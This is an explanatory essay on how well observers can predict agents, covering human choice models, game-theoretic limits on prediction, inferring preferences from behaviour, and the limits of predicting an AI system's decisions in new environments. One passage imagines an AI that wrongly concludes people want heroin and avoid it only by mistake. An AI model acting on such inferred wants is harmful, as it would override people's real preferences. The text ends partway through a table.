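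A model that fits one group of people well can predict another group badly. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) trained a network on an earlier laboratory study and used it to predict what share of people would choose each gamble. Its typical error was about 7 percentage points on new gambles from that study and about 17 on Peterson and colleagues' data.

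The online participants split more evenly between the gambles, even when one was clearly better. Thomas and colleagues suspected that some participants were guessing. They kept the laboratory network but assumed that a fraction of people guess and that the others make some random errors. This cut the typical prediction error to about 12 points. Random error was therefore part of the explanation, but adding it helped because the network already captured the systematic part of people's choices.

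### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to use one model, Centaur, to predict people's choices in many kinds of experiment. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing.

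Centaur predicted these new participants better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. On average, it gave the option a participant chose a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric means, calculated from the published scores.) It also beat a specialised model when the researchers replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and when they tested it on a game with three options, although its training had included no such games. It did much worse on logic problems, which were left out of its training, giving people's answers an average probability of about 19 per cent, though this was still better than Llama's 15.

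In another test, Centaur predicted moves in simple economic games. It was right 64 per cent of the time when the player was human and 35 per cent when the player was an artificial agent with matched statistics. People in the original study were also better at predicting humans than artificial agents. Binz and colleagues took this as evidence that Centaur resembles people. The result also suggests that even a very good model of people may be of little use for predicting other kinds of agent.

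Centaur can also help researchers find simple patterns in apparent errors. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule predicted people's choices less well than Centaur did. Binz and colleagues found that in every choice only Centaur predicted correctly, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They revised the rule to weigh the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability together, and it then fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

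Critics have mostly objected to the idea that Centaur explains how people think. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's choices is evidence that a model matches their mental processes. An observer who only wants predictions can accept both points, since different processes can produce the same policy.

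Other criticisms do affect prediction. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Science (2025) reported that it could recall far too many digits, so an observer who used it to predict how well people remember long lists of numbers would greatly overestimate them. Researchers at Zhejiang University argued that Centaur had probably overfitted, meaning it had learned peculiarities of its training data, as The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human* reported. Overfitting to individual participants can't explain its success with new ones, but Centaur may have learned patterns specific to these experiments. The magic carpets and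 the three-option game are some evidence against this, though both closely resemble experiments in the training data.

### When people change their answers

Even a perfect model of a person can predict their answers with only limited accuracy, because people sometimes answer the same question differently the second time. Suppose a woman answers a long list of two-option questions. A month later, having forgotten her answers, she goes through the list again and answers a fifth of the questions differently.

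If she has a favourite option in every question and picks it with the same probability p each time, the chance that she changes an answer is 2p(1 − p). For this to equal 0.2, p must be about 0.89. An observer who always predicts her favourite will then be right 89 per cent of the time, and no observer with the same information can do better. If instead she is certain about 60 per cent of the questions and effectively flips a coin on the rest, she will still change a fifth of her answers, but the best observer will be right only 80 per cent of the time. Any other mix of probabilities that makes her change a fifth of her answers gives a limit between 80 and 89 per cent.

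Even an observer who knows that the woman picks her favourite 89 per cent of the time, and forecasts exactly that, would give the options she chooses an average probability of only about 70 per cent on the measure used above. Centaur's score of 64 per cent could therefore be close to the best possible or well short of it, depending on how often the participants would have changed their answers.

New information can raise the limit, as it can with the calendar traveller's dates. If the woman changes her answers when she is tired, an observer who knows when she is tired can predict some of the changes.

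### Are some people more consistent than others?

Economists use the critical cost efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how consistent a person's choices are. Suppose that in May meat costs $2 a kilo and vegetables cost $1, and a shopper buys 4 kilos of meat and 2 of vegetables for $10. In June the prices are swapped, and he buys 2 kilos of meat and 4 of vegetables, again for $10. In each month he could have bought the other month's basket for $8. His May choice implies that he prefers the May basket, and his June choice implies the opposite.

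The contradiction disappears if we ignore any basket that would have saved him 20 per cent or less, so his index is 0.8. A score of 1 would mean one ranking fits all his choices, assuming he prefers more to less. The index therefore measures how costly a person's contradictions are, so someone who often makes tiny ones can still score close to 1.

Choi and colleagues found an average index of 0.881 in a 2014 study of choices involving risk. Their work suggested that consistency reflects a general ability to make good decisions and may help explain why some people are wealthier than others. If it is a general ability, people who are consistent in one setting should also be consistent in another.

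Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. The customers made 22 decisions about how to divide tokens between two accounts, knowing that only one, chosen at random, would pay out. The researchers also had records of the meat and vegetables each customer had bought over 24 months. The average consistency index was about 0.94 in both the experiment and the purchase records, but customers' scores in one had essentially no correlation with their scores in the other.

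In a second experiment, 302 customers divided tokens between two accounts, divided money between themselves and a stranger, and chose amounts of ham and tomatoes. Their scores on these tasks had correlations of 0.25 to 0.41. Within the supermarket, correlations between different types of food or different periods were below 0.2.

The correlation may be missing partly because the supermarket scores are a poor measure of how consistent the shoppers are. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's spending shares among the different sets of prices and checked whether the real choices were more consistent than the shuffled ones. The real choices were clearly more consistent for 77 per cent of customers in the experiment, but for only 23 per cent in the supermarket. Promotions, seasons and the time of day also affected how consistent the purchases looked. When the researchers made stronger assumptions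 about what shoppers want, correlations within the supermarket rose, but the correlation between the supermarket and the experiment stayed close to zero. An observer therefore shouldn't assume that someone who is consistent with tokens is also consistent with groceries.

These correlations compare one consistency score with another, so they don't show whether consistent people are easier to predict. To find out, researchers would need to fit a model to some of each person's choices, use it to predict the rest, and check whether the predictions were more accurate for people with higher scores. The result could depend on the model. The woman choosing between the July payments contradicts herself, so a model that assumes a fixed ranking of dated payments would predict her badly, but one that includes hyperbolic discounting would predict all her choices except the tie.

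## Can a rational agent be impossible to predict?

Unlike the agents discussed so far, an agent in a contest often has a reason to hide its next move from the observer. When it does, it can be hard or impossible to predict, even if it is perfectly rational and has fixed goals.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, players A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. If the pennies match, B pays A a dollar. If they don't, A pays B a dollar.

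Suppose A knows that B will show heads with probability q. If A shows heads, he wins a dollar with probability q and loses one with probability 1 − q, so his average gain is 2q − 1 dollars. If he shows tails, his average gain is 1 − 2q dollars. He should therefore always show heads if q is above 1/2 and always show tails if it is below. The two are equally good only when q is 1/2. By the same reasoning, B is indifferent only when A shows heads half the time.

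A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in which the moves are certain, because the losing player would switch. In its only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2. A strategy that picks moves at random with set probabilities is called a mixed strategy.

If B plays this way, A can't use her past moves to predict her next one. His best forecast is even odds in every round, as it was for the coin-flipper choosing hotels. But B has a reason to be random. If she showed heads 60 per cent of the time, A could show heads every time and win an average of 20 cents a round.

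### People against mind-reading machines

People find it hard to play this strategy without a coin. When they make up a sequence of tosses, they tend to switch between heads and tails too often and avoid long runs. Twenty tosses of a fair coin contain a run of at least four heads or four tails about 77 per cent of the time, but someone inventing the sequence might think such a run looks suspicious.

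In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, both at Bell Laboratories, built machines that exploited people's habits to win at matching pennies. Shannon called his a "mind-reading" machine. It distinguished eight situations, according to whether the person had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether he had switched between them. For each situation, it stored whether he had switched or stayed the last two times it arose. If he had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that he would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

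Even with this short memory, the machine can win. Suppose a person switches 70 per cent of the time in every situation. The two stored moves will both be switches 49 per cent of the time, both stays 9 per cent, and one of each 42 per cent. The machine will therefore be right in 58 per cent of rounds (0.49 × 0.7 + 0.09 × 0.3 + 0.42 × 0.5).

Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against people, or about 53 per cent. Luck alone would produce a result this good less than once in a billion attempts. Neither his machine nor Shannon's could have won more than half its rounds, on average, against a fair coin. A person who knew the design of Shannon's machine could beat it by keeping track of its memory and doing the opposite of its prediction whenever it had one.

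### When neither player knows what the other wants

In the dollar game, A can't predict B's next move but can predict her strategy, because the game has only one equilibrium and both players know it. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, asked what happens when rational players have to learn each other's strategies by watching.

In their main example, the prizes are snacks. If both players show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, she buys him a milk shake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, he buys her a coke, and if it is the other way round, he buys her a bag of chips. They play once a day, their tastes never change, and neither knows how much the other likes each snack. Suppose the outcomes are worth this much to B:

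| | A shows heads | A shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| B shows heads | −3 (buys a cone) | 1 (eats chips) |
| B shows tails | 2 (drinks a coke) | −2 (buys a milk shake) |

If B thinks A will show heads with probability p, heads is worth 1 − 4p to A and tails is worth 4p − 2. These are equal only if p is exactly 0.375. For any other forecast, A strictly prefers one side, and if she is perfectly rational, she shows that side for certain. If she valued chips at 1.1 instead of 1, the forecast that made her indifferent would be about 0.383.

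B bases her forecast on her initial beliefs and the moves so far. After ten days there are about a million possible records of those moves, so she could be making at most about a million different forecasts. But her tastes could take any value in a continuous range, so the chance that they make her exactly indifferent at any of those forecasts is zero, however many days the game lasts.

So B shows one side for certain each day, and so does A. If both forecast well, each knows almost for sure what the other will do. But one of them loses whichever moves they make, and a player who foresaw the loss would have made the other move. Therefore, each day at least one of them must be forecasting badly.

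This argument, which Foster and Young credit to James Jordan, assumes that the players care only about today's snack. Players who also care about the future might follow elaborate strategies that involve no randomness and are sometimes predictable. To cover these players, Foster and Young return to the dollar game and add a small random amount to each payoff, drawn once before play begins and known only to the player who receives it.

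Suppose both players forecast well over a long stretch of rounds. Their winnings almost cancel out, and each can secure roughly zero by tossing a coin, so neither can expect much more than zero. If A were nearly certain to show heads in the next round, B would foresee it. She could win almost a dollar in that round and then toss a coin for the rest of the game, which would earn her more than she expects. So neither player can be nearly certain to make either move, and both must randomise in every round of the stretch.

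But a rational player randomises only when indifferent. Here A would have to be indifferent between showing heads throughout the stretch and showing tails throughout, with the best play afterwards in both cases. If the stretch is long enough, the advantage of heads always grows as A's payoffs from heads increase, so at most one value makes the two plans equally good, and the chance of drawing exactly that value is zero.

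### What "impossible" means here

Foster and Young count a player as learning to predict if the average squared gap between the player's forecasts and the opponent's actual move probabilities shrinks to zero as the game goes on. If the opponent randomizes, the player only has to predict the probability of each move, not which move comes up. Bad forecasts are allowed if they become rare enough. Foster and Young prove that, for almost all payoffs the players might draw, at least one player never learns to predict, and play never settles near an equilibrium.

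The result holds whatever the players believe at the start and however they learn from each other's moves. But it assumes that they are perfectly rational and value later rounds less than earlier ones. It also assumes that each player knows the range of the other's possible payoffs but not the actual values, and learns only from observed moves. The random amounts must be small and come from a continuous range. Without these amounts, the game must have two players with exactly opposed interests, and every equilibrium must use all the available moves.

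The assumption of perfect rationality matters most. Suppose the random amounts are at most one cent either way, and both players toss fair coins forever. Each can then predict the other's strategy perfectly, and neither could gain more than a cent a round by doing anything else. The theorem rules this out only because a perfectly rational player would change strategy for even that small gain. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* considers players who test their theories of each other against recent moves, replace those that fail, and choose strategies that are only nearly the best. Real players are surely closer to these, so the theorem gives little reason to think that two people could never learn to predict each other.

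The theorem also allows an outsider to predict both players. In "fictitious play", each player assumes that the other will show heads as often as in the past and chooses the best response. In games like matching pennies, the overall frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium, as Foster and Young note, even though the players keep predicting each other badly. An outsider who knew their payoffs and rule could usually work out every move in advance. The players would not react to this forecast, because they would not see it.

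### A grain of truth

Eight years earlier, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) had reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. They also studied rational players in an endlessly repeated game who don't know each other's strategies. Each player starts with beliefs about what the others might do and updates them by Bayes' rule. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, everyone eventually predicts future play accurately, and play approaches an equilibrium.

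Beliefs are compatible in this sense if they contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the opponent's actual strategy a probability above zero. Suppose A thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that B uses the strategy she is actually using. His forecasts combine all the strategies he considers possible, so the probability they give to any sequence of her moves is at least a thousandth of its true probability. Each time he gives even odds to a move that B is certain to make, the ratio of his probability to the true one halves. This can happen at most nine times in the whole game, because ten halvings would reduce the ratio to 1/1,024, which is less than a thousandth.

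The hard part is finding beliefs that contain a grain of truth for all the players at once. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. If they also consider "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

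The economist John Nachbar argued that this problem is common. Foster and Young illustrate his objection with their snack game. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability each day. A rational player with this belief will almost never be exactly indifferent, so he will show heads for certain on some days and tails for certain on others. This isn't a fixed probability, so each player's hypothesis class leaves out what a rational player with the same beliefs would do.

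### An oracle that both players consult

A player might instead try to consider every strategy that a computer could carry out, including those of players who reason about him. But if A predicts B by running her program, and her program predicts A by running his, neither calculation will finish. Leike and colleagues avoid this with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether another program will output 1 with a probability greater than some number. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability exactly equals that number, in which case it may answer at random.

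A program can also query the oracle about its own output. Suppose a program queries whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle has to answer at random with equal odds, which makes the program output 1 exactly half the time.

Programs with such an oracle can compute every ordinary computable strategy. Leike and colleagues proved that these programs can also compute best responses to beliefs about the whole class of strategies computable with the oracle, so rational players who consider this class can have a grain of truth about one another. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that Leike and colleagues' paper did not fully state or prove a solution to the problem as Kalai and Lehrer had posed it. They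 supply such a solution for repeated games whose rules the players know.

Wyeth and colleagues also explain how this fits with the impossibility results. Nachbar's theorem assumes that for every randomised strategy in the class there is a deterministic one that only makes moves the randomised strategy is reasonably likely to make. The oracle's class doesn't meet this condition, because it contains a strategy that goes through a list of all programs, one per round, and does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for that round's program. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, and in its round it makes a move that the contrary strategy never makes.

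Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, because it requires payoffs drawn from a continuous range, which the oracle's class doesn't allow. The oracle can also influence the players' forecasts just enough to make two moves exactly equal in value.

A computer can approximate a reflective oracle as closely as one likes, but nobody can tell how long it must run to get close enough. All the players must also use the same oracle, since different oracles can settle the ties differently. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate agents, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture. The result therefore shows that rational players could hold beliefs that would let them learn to predict each other, but not how they would come to hold those beliefs.

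Even with a grain of truth, players may not approach an equilibrium if they don't know the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies, one of whom repeats heads, heads, tails while the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds. The second could win every round by doing the opposite of the first player's pattern, but he believes that any change would probably leave him with nothing forever, so he never tries it. Both act rationally on their beliefs, and an observer could predict every move. In a method called Thompson sampling, players instead act from time to time on a possibility drawn at random from their beliefs, and this makes them explore enough to approach an equilibrium.

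### Telling an agent what it will do

A prediction can also fail because the agent hears it. In Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, a machine predicts what people will do next with 99 per cent accuracy. Bob is a rebel. If someone tells him there is a probability of 50 per cent or more that he will do something, he doesn't do it, and if they tell him the probability is lower, he does. The machine is 99 per cent accurate about Bob too, as long as he hasn't seen its prediction. The researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do if they show him its answer.

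Askell breaks the problem down into three assumptions that can't all be true:

- Prediction: some process always predicts correctly what any process will do.
- Rebellion: some process, when given a prediction of its behaviour, always does something else.
- Co-implementation: someone can run the second process on the first one's predictions.

Prediction is the assumption to drop. A two-line program can read a prediction and do the opposite, so Rebellion is easy to satisfy. Co-implementation only requires someone to show Bob the screen, and nothing in the story explains why the machine would break down every time the researchers tried this. Askell also argues that Bob isn't irrational if he enjoys defying predictions. Dropping Prediction means giving up only the claim that the machine can be right about every process in every situation, including those in which its answer changes the result.

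The argument doesn't apply to a secret prediction, because Bob has nothing to react to. The researchers can seal the prediction in an envelope and open it after he acts. They can even write down his whole policy: if they say he will raise his hand, he won't, and if they say he won't, he will. Because the announcement is part of Bob's situation, they can know exactly what he would do after each one and still be unable to announce a true prediction. But secrecy isn't enough if Bob can run a copy of the machine, because he can then work out the prediction himself, and the machine has to predict someone who is predicting its answer.

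Bob is an extreme case because his behaviour jumps at a forecast of 50 per cent, so any probability the machine announces will be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Suppose he instead raised his hand with probability 1 − p after hearing a forecast of p. A forecast of 50 per cent would then be correct. If the chance of an action changes continuously with the announced forecast, at least one forecast will be correct once announced. As the forecast goes from 0 to 1, the curve showing the chance of the action has no breaks and stays between 0 and 1, so it must somewhere meet the line where forecast and chance are equal. The reflective oracle avoids the problem in the same way when it answers the contrary program at random.

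### Agents that reason better than the observer

An agent can be hard to predict even if it is not competing against the observer and does not hear the prediction. If a chess player could foresee every move a stronger player would make, she could play just as well by making the same moves. Yudkowsky calls this uncertainty Vingean, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who thought an author could not write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than himself.

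The argument only rules out predicting every move by one's own thinking. A weak player can often see that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen, and anyone with a copy of a chess program can run it to predict its moves.

As with Kasparov and the lesser grandmaster, the observer may still be able to predict the result, and the wider the gap in ability, the safer the prediction. In the Elo system, the expected score of a player rated D points above the opponent is

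1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

This works only where ability affects the result. Even the most intelligent agent would win half its rounds of matching pennies against a fair coin, the same as anyone else. The observer must also be right about the agent's goal, as the case of Kasparov agreeing to lose showed.

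If an agent's goal is consistent, an observer can use its record to predict its results in new situations. If a chess engine always plays to win, its results against some opponents help predict its results against others, even in positions it has never played. Suppose it instead played to win on a random half of days and to lose on the rest. It would be just as skilful, but an observer who didn't know which kind of day it was would have no better than an even chance of predicting the result, even against a beginner.

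## Does past behaviour reveal what an agent wants or what it will do in new situations?

An observer who predicts a chess engine's results from its goal has to work out that goal, often from the engine's past games alone. How much those games reveal depends on what the observer wants to learn.

Suppose a woman buys coffee at the same kiosk every morning and never buys tea. If her neighbour wants to predict what she will buy tomorrow, her record is enough, provided tomorrow is like the days he has watched. If he wants to predict what she will buy after her doctor tells her to cut down on caffeine, he also has to decide which of her habits will carry over. If he wants to give her a present, he needs to know what she wants, and he may not be able to work that out from her purchases, since she might buy coffee every day even if she longs to give it up.

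### Splitting a policy into wants and reasoning

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores how much the agent wants to take each action in each situation. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's ways of reasoning, good and bad. An observer who uses inverse planning has to assume a planner, as Baker and colleagues did when they assumed that agents mostly take efficient routes. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can infer about the reward function without assuming anything about the planner.

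In this setup, the observer already knows the agent's complete policy, so it can predict the agent perfectly and has nothing more to learn by watching. It only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. Even a choice between coffee and tea can be split in at least three ways.

| Explanation | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | How she chooses | What she buys | What she would buy if she became rational |
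|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Coffee | Coffee |
| Contrarian | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Coffee | Tea |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes coffee whatever the rewards | Coffee | Either |

The contrarian is consistent, like Rubinstein and Salant's man who acts to minimise his own happiness. Whether she is rational depends on what she wants as well as what she buys.

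The neighbour can use any of these explanations to predict her purchases until something changes how she reasons. Suppose she takes a course that makes her perfectly rational without changing what she wants. If she bought coffee because she wanted it, she will keep buying it. If she wanted tea but acted against her own wants, she will switch to tea. If she bought coffee only out of habit, she will have no reason to prefer either. Similarly, a father who always loses to his small daughter at draughts may be playing badly or losing on purpose. Lessons will make him start winning if he was trying to win, but will only help him lose if he was trying to lose.

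Even if the neighbour waits until after the course and sees her switch to tea, he won't know whether the course freed her to get what she wants or brainwashed her. The post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* reduces this problem to an agent with two buttons. The agent presses button 0 until an outsider flips a switch, then presses button 1 until the outsider flips it back. Perhaps the agent wants to press button 0 and the switch overrides its will. Perhaps it wants to press button 1 and the switch releases it from some constraint. Or perhaps it always does what it wants, and the switch changes what it wants.

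### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. So even an observer who knows the policy perfectly can't rule out any reward function from the policy alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a "no free lunch" result, after a family of theorems about how little a learner can achieve without assumptions.

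Two other ambiguities in inferring rewards are less troublesome. Doubling every reward changes neither a rational agent's choices nor its ranking of outcomes, so this ambiguity is harmless. Different rewards can also lead to the same actions in one environment, but an observer can often tell them apart by watching a rational agent in other environments. Watching more environments may not help if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

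This matters most to someone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Suppose a helper must serve the woman either coffee or tea, and her reward for each could be anything from −1 to 1. A helper that always serves coffee could leave her with 2 less reward than tea would have given her, because she might value coffee at −1 and tea at 1. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other rule does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever a helper does without knowing the reward, it loses at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward.

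### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by taking the simplest. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Relativity is simpler, but a physicist would make the same predictions with either theory. In contrast, a helper's explanation of the woman's purchases affects what the helper does, because a helper who believes she is a contrarian will bring her tea.

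Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces both its planner and its reward function. Adding one instruction to that program, to apply the planner to the reward function, makes it produce the policy. The program for an explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.

The three explanations in the table come very close to this limit, and each can be adapted to fit any policy, however foolish. To explain someone as a version of the coffee lover, the observer assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, then assumes she chooses the action with the highest reward. Even walking into a lamp post then counts as something she wanted to do. This explanation adds only a few lines of code to the policy.

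Simplicity also cannot separate the true explanation from one in which the agent wants the exact opposite and always does the opposite of what the true planner would do with those wants. Reversing both the wants and the planner leaves the policy unchanged and barely lengthens the program, since most programming languages have equally short commands for finding the largest and the smallest number in a list.

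Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is considerably longer than the simplest ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's reasoning would include the size of many such errors. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that a short program could extract this information from the policy, since people disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, and some change their minds after hearing an opposing argument.

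This last part is a conjecture, and a critic can reasonably doubt it. The shortest program for a person's policy might combine what she wants with how she reasons, in which case the true explanation would be about as short as the policy. But the coffee lover's explanation and the true explanation's mirror image would be about as short too, so the observer would still need some other reason to choose the true one.

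Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Someone could design a programming language that gives the true explanation a one-letter name, but only if they already knew the explanation. Including the program's running time in the measure doesn't penalise the creature-of-habit explanation, because its planner runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three explanations in the table, but not one that treats the woman as a creature of habit on weekdays and a coffee lover at weekends.

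### Assumptions and other evidence

People judge what others want every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. If the neighbour assumes that people usually choose what they want, he can dismiss the contrarian. If he assumes that people tend to regret their mistakes, he can learn something from her complaints about her coffee habit.

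The models of temptation and forgetfulness described earlier rely on assumptions of this kind, since each specifies in advance how the agent might go wrong. The wrong assumption can lead to alarming conclusions. In a reply to *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a reader imagines an AI that concludes people don't want coffee and drink it only because they can't wake up without it. Another AI might notice that people who try heroin go on to want more, and conclude that people want heroin and avoid it by mistake. Both conclusions can fit everything people do. Most of us would accept the one about coffee and reject the one about heroin because of what we already believe about human wants and errors.

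An observer may also be able to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a full house in a poker game against Bob. Bob can only beat her if he has the two missing tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have decided from his confidence that he has the tens. Calling is rational in both cases, even though the goals are opposites.

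If Alice were a program, the observer could read her code. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Her call alone doesn't show which motive she has, but the code does, as long as the variable named "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. The variables in a human brain have no such labels. Even the full program of the two-button agent is consistent with all three interpretations, so knowing how an agent works reduces the need for assumptions but doesn't remove it.

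### What a known mistake can reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational agent's wants are often easier to learn than a rational agent's, if the observer knows exactly how the irrational agent departs from rationality.

In one simulation, a driver behind another car can either merge between two cars in the next lane or overtake by swerving off the road. The driver has one of four reward functions, which differ in how much weight they give to speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges under all four, so the observer learns nothing about how much it values speed. A short-sighted driver merges if it cares little about speed but swerves off the road if it cares a lot.

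| Steps the driver plans ahead | Average probability the observer gives to the true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

These figures are geometric means calculated from the published scores. Guessing among the four rewards would give 25 per cent, so watching the far-sighted driver does not help. Watching the driver who plans three steps ahead helps about as much as ruling out two of the four rewards.

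Random errors can also help an observer infer what an agent wants. A perfectly rational agent always picks the better of two options, however small the difference. But under the noise model that Baker and colleagues used, with β = 1, an agent picks the better option 73 per cent of the time if it is worth one unit more, and 95 per cent of the time if it is worth three units more. Over many choices, an observer can therefore use the error rate to infer how strongly the agent prefers the better option, even though the errors make each choice harder to predict. Chan and colleagues proved that in some cases rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while the complete policy of a noisy agent reveals everything about it.

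They also simulated agents with eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small, randomly generated environments. For seven of the eight, including optimism, short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting, the observer learned more about the reward from an agent with some strength of the bias than from a rational agent. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses. Extreme biases often made the reward harder to infer.

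The advantage disappears if the observer has the wrong model of how the agent plans. In another simulation, a short-sighted agent walks to a small reward nearby because it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An observer that assumes the agent is rational apart from random errors concludes that the nearby reward must be nearly as good as the distant one, or better. It can end up with worse beliefs than if it had ignored the agent and kept its initial guess. An observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did better, but it needed a precise model of the bias to learn more than it would from a rational agent.

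This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Chan and colleagues gave their observer the planner. They also simulated their agents and gave each one a single bias. People have many biases at once, and researchers have no independent record of a person's true reward to check an inference against. To infer that reward from the person's behaviour, they would have to assume a planner themselves.

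### Bounds on behaviour in a new environment

The neighbour may care only about predicting what the woman will do when circumstances change, not about what she wants. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how far an observer can make such predictions about a competent AI system when the observer knows the system's goal but has seen only part of its policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knew the whole policy and had to find the goal.

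The observer assumes that the agent acts on a world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and always takes the decision with the highest expected payoff according to that model. The observer also assumes that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it has watched the agent. The agent only has to behave as if it had a world model. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt gives some support for assuming one, by showing that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

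In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to cure as many patients as possible. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. In the training environment, 40 per cent of patients are at level 1. Treatment A cures half of these patients and treatment B cures all of them. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure at level 1.

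We can't be sure that the AI will choose B, because the patients who were at level 1 without the drug may differ from the rest in other ways that affect how well each treatment works. The training data don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond at level 1, so the AI could believe anything about their response.

| Share of all patients cured at level 1 | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
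| If the treatment cures none of the other 60% | 20% | 40% |
| If the treatment cures all of the other 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Under one world model that fits the data | 20% | 80% |
| Under another world model that fits the data | 80% | 40% |

The AI's estimate of B's advantage over A can therefore range from −40 percentage points (40 minus 80) to +80 (100 minus 20). The AI chooses B under one of the two world models and A under the other. The data fit both models equally well, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

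To rule out a treatment, the observer has to show that its best case is worse than the other treatment's worst case. This becomes possible if more of the training patients were already at level 1. With 90 per cent at level 1 and the same cure rates among them, A would cure between 45 and 55 per cent of all patients and B between 90 and 100 per cent, so the AI would certainly choose B. With these cure rates, the observer needs more than two thirds of the training patients to be at level 1. If half or fewer are, the observer can't rule out either treatment, whatever the cure rates.

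Bellot and colleagues proved that for changes like this one, which fix a variable at a known value, no observer can derive tighter bounds from the same data and assumptions. If the bounds don't rule out a decision, that decision is the best one under some world model that fits the data. To narrow the bounds, the observer has to watch the agent in more environments or learn more about what causes what.

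### When the bounds are too wide to help

The bounds become wider if the observer knows less about the change or about the agent.

| What the observer knows | Lowest possible advantage of B over A | Lowest possible advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The drug puts everyone at level 1 | −40 points | −80 points |
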